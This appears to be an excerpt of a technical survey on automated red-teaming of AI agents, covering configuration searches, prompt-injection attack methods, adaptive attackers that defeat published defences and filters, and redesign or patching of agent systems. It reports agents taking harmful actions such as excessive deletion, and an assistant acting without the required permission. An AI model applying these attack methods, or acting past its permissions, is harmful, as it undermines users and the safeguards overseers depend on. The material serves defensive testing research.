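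Scans check a skill for faults such as malware or hidden instructions, while *CONTRA* searches for setups in which the agent misuses a skill that may be sound. For example, an email skill is useful because it can delete messages, but an agent may misuse that ability. Removing the four-fifths of a repository's popular skills that are dangerous in some configuration would be impractical, and the fix usually belongs in the agent's settings. The scans' figures also do not measure how many skills are malicious, because a flag may be a false alarm.

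When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, it told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe" and warned that a skill that uses plain language to direct an agent towards harm won't match any virus signature.

Scanners also disagree with one another. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and a set of fixed rules on 67,453 skills. SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. Among flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three scanners agreed on just 0.69% of all skills. The scanners inspect different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub's automated review classified as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8% of them. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that the review classified as only suspicious. None of the three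 fully observes what an agent does when it runs a skill.

The range of scanners has grown since. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) lists the scanners ClawHub ran as of November 2026, including its own rule-based engine as well as SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses an agent as the reviewer. Even an agent's more intelligent reading of a skill can't reveal which persona and schedule a customer will combine with it.

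The main argument for keeping scans is that searches take a lot of computing time. *CONTRA* needed about eight hours on a high-end graphics chip for each skill. At that rate, covering all the skills that Koc and colleagues collected would take around 540,000 chip-hours. More realistically, a repository would scan every skill, and the company behind the office assistant would run a search on the few skills it ships.

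### Whether misconfiguration is riskier than attack

Nöther and colleagues go further, inferring from the same 100 skills that a misconfigured agent "poses a substantially greater risk" than one under attack from outside. Asking the agent outright for each of 309 harmful actions worked 1.3% of the time, and hiding the request in a tool's output worked 7.8% of the time. *CONTRA* succeeded 38.2% of the time.

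The comparison is uneven because *CONTRA* had up to 125 attempts at each action and used the score from each attempt to choose the next. For the injections, the model that builds the simulated tools received an extra instruction to plant the harmful request, and Nöther and colleagues describe no search for better versions. If every attempt had an independent 7.8% chance of working, six attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.922⁶, or 39%, of the actions. Attempts on the same action are not independent in practice, so closing the gap would take more than six. But real attackers can also revise an injection that fails, which this baseline leaves out.

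The configuration search also had more access. It could rewrite seven files and the user's task, while the injection search could only add text to one tool's output. A fair test would give both searches the same number of attempts, the same judge and the same kind of feedback. Even then, it would only compare how easily each kind of failure can be found. Risk also depends on how often users write such files and how often strangers send such messages, which the experiment doesn't measure.

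The agent regularly refused when the user directly asked for a harmful action, but *CONTRA* found configurations in which it took more than a third of the same actions. A team that tests only direct requests could therefore badly overestimate how safe its agent is.

### Ordinary requests and ordinary memories

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from stronger models and working software. Its program, AutoElicit, varies only the wording of the user's request to an agent that operates a desktop computer. The program first proposes a harm that might plausibly occur during an ordinary task and a small wording change to make that harm more likely. It then runs the agent and uses a summary of what happened to revise the wording, up to ten times. Each version must pass a check for realism and harmlessness before it is given to the agent.

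When Jones and colleagues removed that check, the search found fewer failures, and those it found were less realistic. Wording that points too openly to the harm may make the agent more cautious.

To exclude failures that were there from the start, they also ran each original task five times with two of the agents and, in their main tests of those agents, kept only the tasks that never caused harm. AutoElicit then produced harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku for up to 72.5% of its starting ideas for operating-system tasks. For Claude 4.5 Opus, a more capable model, the rate on a smaller sample was 85%. These rates are not comparable with *CONTRA*'s 39.2%, because AutoElicit had already discarded the unpromising ideas. They also include errors by the automatic evaluator. On 30 operating-system ideas chosen for their severity, it counted 93% as successes against Opus, and people confirmed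 57%.

Vague clean-up requests that led to excessive deletion were again a recurring pattern. This pattern appeared with different models on a real desktop, so *CONTRA*'s simulated tools are unlikely to have created it. The requests also caused harm when given to seven other agents. For each agent, between 35% and 54% of 117 requests that people had confirmed caused harm in at least one of three runs. A team can therefore keep the requests it finds as a low-effort first test for the next model it adopts.

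Accurate memories can weaken an agent in a similar way. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, put the same harmful questions to models with and without memories of everyday conversations. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the questions without memory, and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with it, depending on the memory system. The increase was largest when the memories matched the subject of the question. After conversations about money trouble, for instance, a model became more willing to help with financial wrongdoing. The person asking is misusing the assistant here, but nobody planted the memories. A search over memory files could start with memories related to the target action.

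A search doesn't have to be guided by a judge. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, borrow from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs. Their program, U-Fuzz, changes either the user's question or one item in the agent's memory, and compares the result with that of an unaltered run. It builds on cases that reach a memory, or a combination of memories, that no earlier case reached. Verdicts on whether the agent failed go into a separate record and don't affect the search.

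This keeps the search from generating more and more cases that the judge scores wrongly. It should also keep the search varied, though it spends effort on novel but harmless cases. U-Fuzz looks for mundane failures, such as relying on an address after the user has corrected it. In the office assistant, that mistake could still send a contract to the wrong firm.

### System prompts and the software around a model

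Persona text can also make a model less likely to refuse plainly harmful requests. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) used a genetic algorithm to find the personas under which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini refused least. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best. As the search went on, more of the personas shared a few stylistic traits, including short sentences and self-deprecating humour. A reviewer looking for dangerous instructions would have no reason to object to these traits.

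Changing all the software around a model can have a much larger effect. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four models, first alone and then inside five agent programs built for scientific work. They compared ready-made configurations and did not run a search. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave at least one harmful answer in three tries to 2% of the requests. Inside the five programs, that rate ranged from 2% to 72%, although nobody had disguised the requests.

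The newest model they tested, GPT-6-Luna, did better on undisguised requests, where none of the surrounding programs raised its rate. But when an attacking program rewrote the requests in response to the model's replies, the attacker succeeded 2% of the time against the model alone and between 8% and 30% of the time against the model inside the surrounding programs. In some other pairings, the surrounding program made the model safer. Lee and colleagues don't yet know which parts of the programs are responsible. To find out, they would have to vary the instructions, tools and number of model calls separately.

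A configuration that is weak with one model is worth testing with another, but it may not be weak there. In *OpenART*, the correlation between two models' rankings of agent programs by vulnerability averaged 0.65. Programs that were more vulnerable with one model tended to be more vulnerable with the other, but there were many exceptions.

Some tools let the red side vary everything at once. One is Petri, which *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes as a leading tool for automated evaluation. Its "auditor" model invents the whole scenario for the target model, including the user's messages, the tools and the results they return. This covers far more situations than editing seven files. But a failure may depend on a tool or situation that no customer will ever have, so the team must work out afterwards whether it could happen in its own product.

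### Sampling settings

The simplest configuration search varies only how randomly the model chooses its words. In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that changing these settings was enough to get harmful answers from openly available models that normally refused. The main setting is temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. At higher values, it picks less likely words more often, including words that begin an answer it would usually refuse to give.

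*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) later measured the extent of this instability by testing 876 harmful requests on four small models under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts under different settings. Higher temperatures made the verdicts less stable, but full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. Some of the variation is noise, as 5% to 12% of the verdicts changed even at temperature zero.

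Newer sampling methods keep text coherent at temperatures that used to produce gibberish, which makes those temperatures more attractive for creative work. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) tested seven models at temperature 2. A single sample preserved 91.9% of the refusals the models gave at temperature zero. With ten samples, however, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused requests got at least one coherent answer. The paper's remedy is to start each reply at temperature zero and keep it if it turns out to be a refusal, which raised the share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%.

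Drawing samples is an inefficient way to find a rare harmful response. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) proposes searching the responses a model could give under a particular sampling method for a harmful one that is likely enough to matter. Finding one shows that the model is unsafe for that request and those settings, but finding none does not show that it is safe, because the search covers only part of an enormous space of possible responses.

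### Permissions that have no effect

Permissions can be difficult to search because a setting may not work as labelled. They should otherwise be the easiest settings to search, since most are simple choices such as "allow", "ask" or "deny". *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) replayed 89 vulnerabilities in eight agents after switching off automatic approval. Six still worked in Kimi Code CLI, a programming agent, because it accepted the user's "deny" rules but never loaded them. Three still worked in OpenClaw because it skipped the approval check on its default route for running local commands.

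Commercial products have similar faults. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) manually tested the settings of several agents by repeating the same tasks under each option. Claude created an email draft without asking even though the policy was to ask every time, and the researchers reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July 2026. In Claude Cowork, permission to delete files was supposed to end when the user began a new task, but the old task kept the permission and could use it again if the user returned to that task.

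A simulator in which permissions work as labelled would miss all of these faults. Before searching over the office assistant's permissions, a team should try each option on the real product and check whether the log shows an approval request before the action. If it doesn't, the search would be comparing settings that have different labels but behave the same way.

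## Searching for attacks on one fixed configuration

Once a team has chosen the settings it wants to release, it can keep them fixed and search for inputs that defeat them. For the office assistant, every run now starts with the same system prompt, permissions and schedule, and only inputs such as a stranger's email change.

The easiest test is to replay a list of known attacks, but the developers may have trained or tuned the system on those same attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works, revise each failed attempt and have plenty of computing power. They tested 12 published defences this way. Attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences in their original evaluations, but rose above 90% for most of them in the new tests.

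### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues divide the cycle of searching and judging into four steps, which most such attacks share.

1. Propose. The attacker writes one or more candidate texts.
2. Score. The attacker runs the target on each candidate and measures how close it came to the goal.
3. Select. The attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
4. Update. The attacker changes whatever the next proposals will depend on, which may be the text itself, an archive of past attempts or the weights of an attacker model.

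*CONTRA*'s search over configuration files has the same shape, with edited files in place of attack texts.

Scoring is the hardest step to design because the search needs a graded score. Nasr and colleagues found that the probability of the desired output was a poor guide in their search for attacks on agents. They showed the attacking model what the target had done and had a second model rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

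The methods a team can use depend on its access to the target. With white-box access, it can calculate how each part of the input affects the output. With less access, it may see only the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, or only the finished reply. A company that rents its model from a developer usually has one of these more limited kinds of access.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | When to choose it |
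|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The target's weights | Up to hundreds of thousands of queries per attack | The team has the weights and wants to find strings that people would not write |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies and a score | Training the attacker, after which each attack is cheap | The team will test many scenarios or many versions |
| Search led by a language model | Replies | Tens to hundreds of runs per scenario | The team is testing one product, or starting out |

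**Gradient methods.** A gradient shows how a small change to the input would affect the score. Text can't change by small amounts, so the method swaps in whole tokens (words or pieces of words) that roughly match the suggested change, then checks whether the score improves. The best-known version, GCG, optimises a string of 20 tokens in 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence, an optimised safety prompt called RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They consider current gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend working directly with text. However, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) points out that white-box methods can find unnatural but effective inputs that human testers often miss.

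In **reinforcement learning**, the update step changes the attacker model's own weights. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacker makes five attempts at a task in each of 32 separate sessions, seeing the target's reply and a score after each attempt. Training then makes the behaviour in the better sessions more likely. The attacker may learn to exploit the score. Against one defence, it raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence.

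Training also needs some early successes. Suppose the attacker makes K attempts at a task, each with probability s of success, and learns by comparing the successes with the failures. The comparison is informative only if the group contains both, which has probability

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

When each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 57% of groups of eight attempts are informative, but fewer than 1% are when the chance is 0.1%. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Climbing the Hill* that a small attacker model had no successes to learn from against two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, and still succeeded 0% of the time after training directly against either one.

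To fix this, Yin and colleagues trained the same attacker on increasingly resistant targets: GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. The attacker then broke 45.0% of test cases against Terra within ten tries, compared with 1.6% without the Luna stage. The starting point mattered as much. Against Luna, an attacker that started on GPT-5-nano reached 87.5%, while one that started on the weaker GPT-4o-mini reached 1.4%. Yin and colleagues recommend checking before each stage that the current attacker sometimes beats the next target, because otherwise a result of 0% from a trained attacker may mean only that the training never got started.

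In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate that a three-stage course of this kind takes at least 78 hours of GPU time, and more if the targets are paid commercial models. But the attacker can be reused. The one that Yin and colleagues trained against Terra also worked on six models it had not encountered in training, succeeding in 22% to 95% of test cases within ten tries.

**Search led by a language model** changes no model weights. The language model reads earlier attempts, their scores and the target's responses, then writes new attempts. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote eight candidates per round, and allowed up to 800 queries per scenario. Progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

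Simpler versions organise their attempts in different ways. PAIR revises one attack through a conversation, while TAP develops several branches as a tree. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested both in *AutoRedTeamer*. On Llama-3.1-70B, both succeeded on 60% of harmful requests, but PAIR needed 26 model calls per request and TAP needed 762. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 66% and PAIR on 53%. Zhou and colleagues' own system records which combinations of known attacks have worked and uses that record to choose the next one. It reached 82% on the Llama model with 14 calls per request, plus 82 calls outside the main evaluation.

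For a given number of queries, an attacker succeeds more often by refining its attack after each reply than by making independent attempts. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *GPT-Red*, using the same untrained attacker model for both, and found that the advantage of refinement grew with the number of queries.

The search can run on a replica, so only the finished attack reaches the real system. Wallace and colleagues gave their trained attacker, GPT-Red, a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red tried out messages on the simulation before attacking the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut an item's price to 50 cents, to have an expensive new item ordered and sold at that price, and to cancel another customer's order. The office assistant's makers could do the same with their private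 mail server.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks.
- Four add a filter that looks for attacks.
- Two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time on a different task and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs.

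All four approaches to defence failed. Search succeeded more than 95% of the time against Spotlighting. Against MetaSecAlign, a model with defensive training, it raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter, had the lowest attack success rate, at 71%. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did, so keeping the design secret gave only modest protection. Human contestants in the same study also beat every defence they faced.

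Most of the paired figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks and some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. Attack success is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

| Model | Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
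|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, while search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios. A team relying on the static attack would have concluded that all eight versions were equally safe. The medians leave out scenarios that search failed to break, so they understate the effort an attacker should expect.

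The headline success rate of 90% depends on the model as well as the defence. It describes Gemini and the two Llama-based models far better than GPT-5 Mini, against which search never exceeded 81%. Spotlighting cut the success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a large drop even for a test with only 80 scenarios, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt made systems no more robust. They expect more attempts would close such gaps, but did not run them.

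They also left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent makes its plan before reading any outside data. These designs suit fewer tasks, but rewording an injection can't change a plan that is already fixed, so most of these attacks would have failed against them.

### What newer models show

OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those rates don't describe their current products. Later tests on AgentDojo used the same kind of static attack but different selections of scenarios, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

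| Target | Static attack | Best adaptive result | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | Up to 800 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 72.5% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0% | 29.9% | 10 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 10.4% | 87.4% | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.1% | 6.2% | 529 |

Yin and colleagues trained the attackers that produced the results for GPT-5.6 and Qwen. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, their attacker succeeded in 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6-Luna, while the static attack succeeded in none. Replaying old attacks is therefore as misleading for some recent models as it was in 2025.

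Haiku 5.5 is the exception. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers on 97 scenarios, and none succeeded in more than six, while the static template alone succeeded in four. This is good evidence that Haiku resists these attackers, but none of them had trained against it, and such training can make a large difference. When Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, its success rate within ten tries rose from 35.5% to 82.3%.

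GPT-5.6 itself looks much safer in OpenAI's own tests. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's average success rate against it was below 4%, even though GPT-Red could test attacks on the model before submitting one. An average per attempt will be lower than a success rate over ten tries, but Yin and colleagues' attacker also did better on single attempts, succeeding 10.4% of the time against Terra and 41.7% against Luna. The two sets of tests used different scenarios and allowed different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker with a different training history may have found weaknesses that GPT-Red had missed. A team that has used one attacker to repair its system should test the repaired system with another.

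### Keeping a grid of different attacks

A search that keeps only its highest-scoring attacks tends to produce many versions of the same attack. The blue side may then repair that weakness and leave the others open. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which a general adaptive attacker broke 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When testers restricted it to a single technique, it broke 64%. The general search evidently underused a technique that was available to it.

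MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, counters this tendency by sorting candidates into a grid. Each cell covers a range of characteristics and keeps only its best candidate. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell, so a mediocre attack of a rare type can survive and serve as a starting point later. Nasr and colleagues used this method with length and diversity as the two dimensions. It did better than a simple evolutionary search in a few settings, but they doubt the choice of algorithm matters much.

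Rainbow Teaming (2024) applied the idea to jailbreaks, using a grid with categories of harm on one axis and styles of attack on the other. It fills the whole grid in advance, which took about 6,000 model calls in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. The resulting attacks, though varied, worked on only 18% of requests to Llama-3.1-70B.

AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis released in November 2026, replaces the grid with a published catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques. For each scenario, it can first try a known attack, called the seed. It then writes one injection for every entry in the catalogue. Finally, it revises the injections that failed, using a judge model's diagnosis and keeping each one within its original catalogue entry. By default, it stops at the first success.

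The table compares two versions of AutoPI with two other attackers on Qwen3.6-35B. It gives the attack success rate and coverage, which is the number of techniques with at least one success across the benchmark. PIMiner builds a library of attack strategies before it starts. For the success rates, each attacker had about the same amount of computing or less, including any training. The coverage figures for the two other attackers come from longer runs.

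| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Chip-seconds per attempt, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' trained attacker | 84.1% | 21 | At least 4.7 |
| AutoPI, revising the seed only | 68.2% | 20 | 0.6 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 14.5 |
| AutoPI, full catalogue | 42.9% | 31 | 0.6 |

The trained attacker broke about twice as many scenarios as the full version of AutoPI but relied heavily on a few techniques. More than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. Revising the seed worked well on AgentDojo because the benchmark's own template was already a strong attack. On a second benchmark, where the same template broke no scenarios, the full catalogue broke 14 of 41 and revising the seed broke 12.

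AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it generates its attacks from the same catalogue used to score them. To check for this, Damianakis and Psounis compared equal numbers of successes, and AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. They also measured how far apart the attacks were in meaning, without using the catalogue. By that measure, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI over all scenarios, but AutoPI led on those that the seed couldn't break. Working through a catalogue seems to broaden a search, though by less than the table suggests, and it can't find techniques that nobody has catalogued.

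For the office assistant, a team could revise the strongest known attack to learn how easily the assistant fails, then work through the catalogue to collect different failures for the blue team.

### Searching over the attacking program

In all these methods, people design the attacking program. In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan and colleagues search for the program itself. A language model, GPT-5, reads an archive of attack programs with their success rates and writes several new ones. Each new program runs on a small set of harmful requests, and the best one then gets a full test and joins the archive.

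Within six generations, this process produced a program that succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 60% for the best program designed by people. Programs developed against small open models also worked on commercial ones without further adjustment. They succeeded on every request to GPT-5.1 and 88% of those to GPT-5.2, but fewer than half of those to Claude Haiku 4.5.

The search still depends on the initial programs and the model that designs new ones. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two programs in the initial archive, progress stopped after the second generation. Results were also worse when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer. The designs were often familiar, and all ten generations against Llama-2 used a genetic algorithm. This kind of search makes most sense for a team that will use the resulting program on many systems, since an existing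 program is usually enough for a single office assistant.

### How capable the attacker needs to be

The result of each search also depends on which model does the attacking. Panfilov and colleagues measured this with more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, using four jailbreak methods run by language models. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse such work. They measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

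More capable models were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. What mattered most was the gap between the two. If a and t are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, and logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)), the typical relationship was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 · (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79

where ASR is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. For two equally capable models, this gives a success rate of 31%. If the attacker scores 62% and the target 80%, the rate falls to 9%. With the roles reversed, it rises to 68%.

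A better judge inside the loop didn't make up for a weak attacker. When Panfilov and colleagues changed the judge but kept the attacker, the success rate over 25 attempts barely changed. Better judges only helped pick the most promising single attempt. A team with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the attacker first, though it still needs a reliable judge to confirm the findings.

Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their test scores predicted, probably because of unusually strict safety training. Special training can also make an attacker more successful than the curve predicts. Panfilov and colleagues warned that their formula might not capture this. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained appears to be an example, although it wrote injections rather than jailbreaks. It has only four billion parameters, yet it broke nearly half of the test cases against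 GPT-6-Luna, while the same model without the training broke none.

The curve is therefore most useful for judging tests with untrained attackers. An attacker far less capable than the target will probably have a low success rate against almost any target, so a low rate is weak evidence that this one is unusually safe.

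## Letting a blue side redesign or patch the system

Once the red side has found attacks that work, the blue side has to change the system. The company behind the office assistant rents its model, so it can't retrain it. According to Santander's *optimize your guardrail policy against attacks*, which describes a repair tool built at the bank, many teams are in this position. A third party may host the model, or retraining may cost too much or need too many approvals. The blue side then has to change the configuration instead. It can redesign the system by changing which agents there are and what each one does, or keep the design and patch its weaknesses one at a time.

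### Redesigning a team of agents

Nöther and colleagues built *MaMa* to redesign systems in which several agents share the work. They define a system as a triple (A, T, G). A is the set of agents, each with a name, a short description, written instructions and some tools. T is the set of tools. G records which agents can message each other directly. The company might split the office assistant into a mail agent, a calendar agent, and a planner that reads the employee's request and is linked to the other two.

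The attacker can rewrite the instructions of a set number of agents, normally one, but can't change T or G. The search repeats four steps:

1. A designer model, GPT-5.1, takes an earlier design from the archive and makes one change. For example, it may rewrite an agent's instructions, add or delete an agent, write a few new tools, or change the rule for which agent acts next.
2. The new design does ordinary work ten times without an attacker, and a judge rates the quality.
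3. An attacker model, Qwen3-32B, makes 25 attempts to cause harm. Before each attempt, it sees the five strongest attacks so far.
4. The five strongest attacks overall go into the archive with the design. The designer reads a summary of each, with its safety score, when it next builds on that design.

After 25 designs, the search returns the one with the highest sum of quality and safety under attack. It picks its starting points with the same formula as *CONTRA*, but sets γ to 3, so a design that scores one point below the best gets only 5% of the best design's weight. It sets λ to 0.3 to keep some variety.

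Nöther and colleagues give a simplified example from a real run. A central planner sent instructions to the agents that carried out actions. Nothing checked those instructions, so an attacker who controlled the planner could order the other agents to take harmful actions. After reading these attacks, the designer added a safety agent to review and filter the planner's instructions. Taking over the planner no longer worked, so the attacker had to use weaker attacks, such as taking over one of the acting agents directly.

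This repair works only if the attacker controls just one agent. If the attacker corrupts the safety agent, the planner is still uncompromised, but if it corrupts both, the original weakness returns. One poisoned email might reach both agents, and if they run on the same model, the same trick may work on both. A reviewer that never reads the email itself should be harder to corrupt.

### How much safer the redesigned systems were

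The starting systems already had common protections, such as limiting each agent to the tools it needs. The table gives safety scores from 1 to 5, averaged over the five least safe runs.

| Task | Starting system, no attacker | Starting system, attacked | Redesigned system, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
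| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

For the personal assistant, the judge's instructions assign a 1 to extremely dangerous actions, a 2 to serious ones such as large unrequested payments, a 3 to small unrequested payments, and a 4 to minor annoyances. The redesign therefore reduced serious harm to mostly minor harm, but didn't eliminate it.

Quality stayed about the same for travel planning and improved on the other three tasks, with final scores between 3.4 and 4.1 out of 5. A version of the search that ignored safety produced less safe systems that often performed no better on the tasks. The starting systems were simple, so there was room to improve both safety and quality. A team that has tuned its product for months may face a harder trade-off.

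Many of the finished designs require one agent to request an action, another to draft it and a third to approve it. Nöther and colleagues also list agents that monitor the others for suspicious behaviour, but some of this monitoring happens too late to prevent harm. For instance, when a corrupted agent sent spam, other agents noticed and sent an apology. An apology would help little if the office assistant had emailed a contract to a stranger.

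The search tends to keep designs that the judge overrates, so tests under new conditions are more informative than the search's own scores. Nöther and colleagues tried four models as the agents and two as the attacker. Safety never fell below 3.7 in any of the 32 combinations of task, agent model and attacker. Most systems designed to survive one corrupted agent also stayed fairly safe with up to three. Safety dropped steeply with more than three, when the attacker often controlled over half the agents.

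They also tried two attacks that the search had not covered. In one, the attacker had to cause a specific harmful action instead of choosing its own. In the other, the attacker planted instructions in a tool's output. The comparison includes "guardian agents", a published defence that intercepts messages and tool calls and stops the run if it detects something malicious. The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

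| Task | Attack | Tool limits only | Guardian agents | *MaMa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Specific action | 56% | 52% | 17% |
| Travel planning | Planted instructions | 21% | 10% | 1% |
| Personal assistant | Specific action | 39% | 31% | 15% |
| Personal assistant | Planted instructions | 46% | 30% | 24% |
| Financial articles | Specific action | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Financial articles | Planted instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
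| Writing code | Specific action | 47% | 45% | 25% |
| Writing code | Planted instructions | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The redesigned systems did best, or about as well as the best alternative, in every row. But the personal assistant, which most resembles the office assistant, still followed planted instructions about a quarter of the time. The planted-instruction attack is based on AgentDojo, and an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

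The attackers were also much weaker than the designer. Nöther and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the attacker because more heavily safeguarded models refused the role. GPT-5-mini did worse as an attacker despite its general ability. Given Panfilov and colleagues' results, a team using this method should test the finished design against the strongest attacker available.

A search took between two and almost five days on a server with two high-end graphics chips. For the personal assistant, running 625 attacks and 250 ordinary tasks took four and a half days, or about seven minutes per run. The paid models cost only $72.15. Nöther and colleagues suggest predicting each design's scores instead of running it in full, which might save much of this time. A company would also have to retest the design after adding a tool, because the search only considered attacks through the tools the design already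 had.

### Alternating attack and repair

In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a red agent finds weaknesses in a system and a blue agent repairs them without changing the design. The agents take turns, with no training. Both start each round with no memory of the last one, so only the repaired system carries over.

The main test covered ten vulnerabilities in ordinary software, a web application for managing a pharmacy. The red agent had up to 30 turns to break in. It then wrote a report naming the file, the faulty code and the cause. The blue agent used the report to find the fault, edited the code and restarted the application to check that it still ran. If the repair failed, the blue agent could retry up to three times. The process ran for up to five rounds, and would have stopped earlier if the number of vulnerabilities had stayed the same for three rounds in a row.

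The defence success rate was 80% by the third round and 90% by the fifth. Meanwhile, the red agent's total of different successful exploits rose from five to seven. Huang and colleagues compared this with a "cooperative" team of agents that repaired the application without an attacker. In up to 60% of that team's results, the attack failed because the repair had broken the service. *RvB* had no such cases. It also used 18% fewer tokens, because the blue agent spent less effort looking for faults.

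### True and fake defence success

A patch that deletes the pharmacy's order page stops every attack on that page, so it would pass a test that only repeats the attack. Huang and colleagues therefore run two tests after each repair, one to check whether the attack still works and one to check whether the service still works, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Service works | Service broken |
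|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | True defence success | Fake defence success |
| Attack works | Not repaired | Not repaired, and now broken |

The true defence success rate is the share of cases in the top-left cell. Suppose a blue side handles ten vulnerabilities. It properly repairs four, stops the attack but breaks the service in five, and fails to stop the attack in the last. Its true rate is 40% and its fake rate is 50%, but a team that tested its repairs only by rerunning the attacks would report 90%.

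The paper's text and formula define "fake defence success rate" differently. The text defines it as the share of cases in which the attack fails only because the service is down, which is 50% here. The formula counts every failed attack, which gives 90%. The "service disruption rate" matches the text's definition, and the 60% and 0% figures are values of that rate. Its formula leaves out the bottom-right cell, so a patch that broke the service without stopping the attack would not raise it.

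The difference between 60% and 0% is large, but ten vulnerabilities in one application are a small sample. A method that broke the service a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of ten clean results. The 90% success rate is nine out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. Several faults in one application may also have similar causes, so the blue agent may have needed fewer distinct repairs than there were faults.

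The comparison also doesn't show that repeated rounds caused the improvement. The cooperative team had no attack reports, and a report that names the faulty line helps any programmer. A fairer comparison would give that team the same reports in a single batch. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) says the method worked with several other models, but it comes from the same laboratory as the original paper, shares several of its authors and gives the same headline figures.

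### Writing rules for a filter

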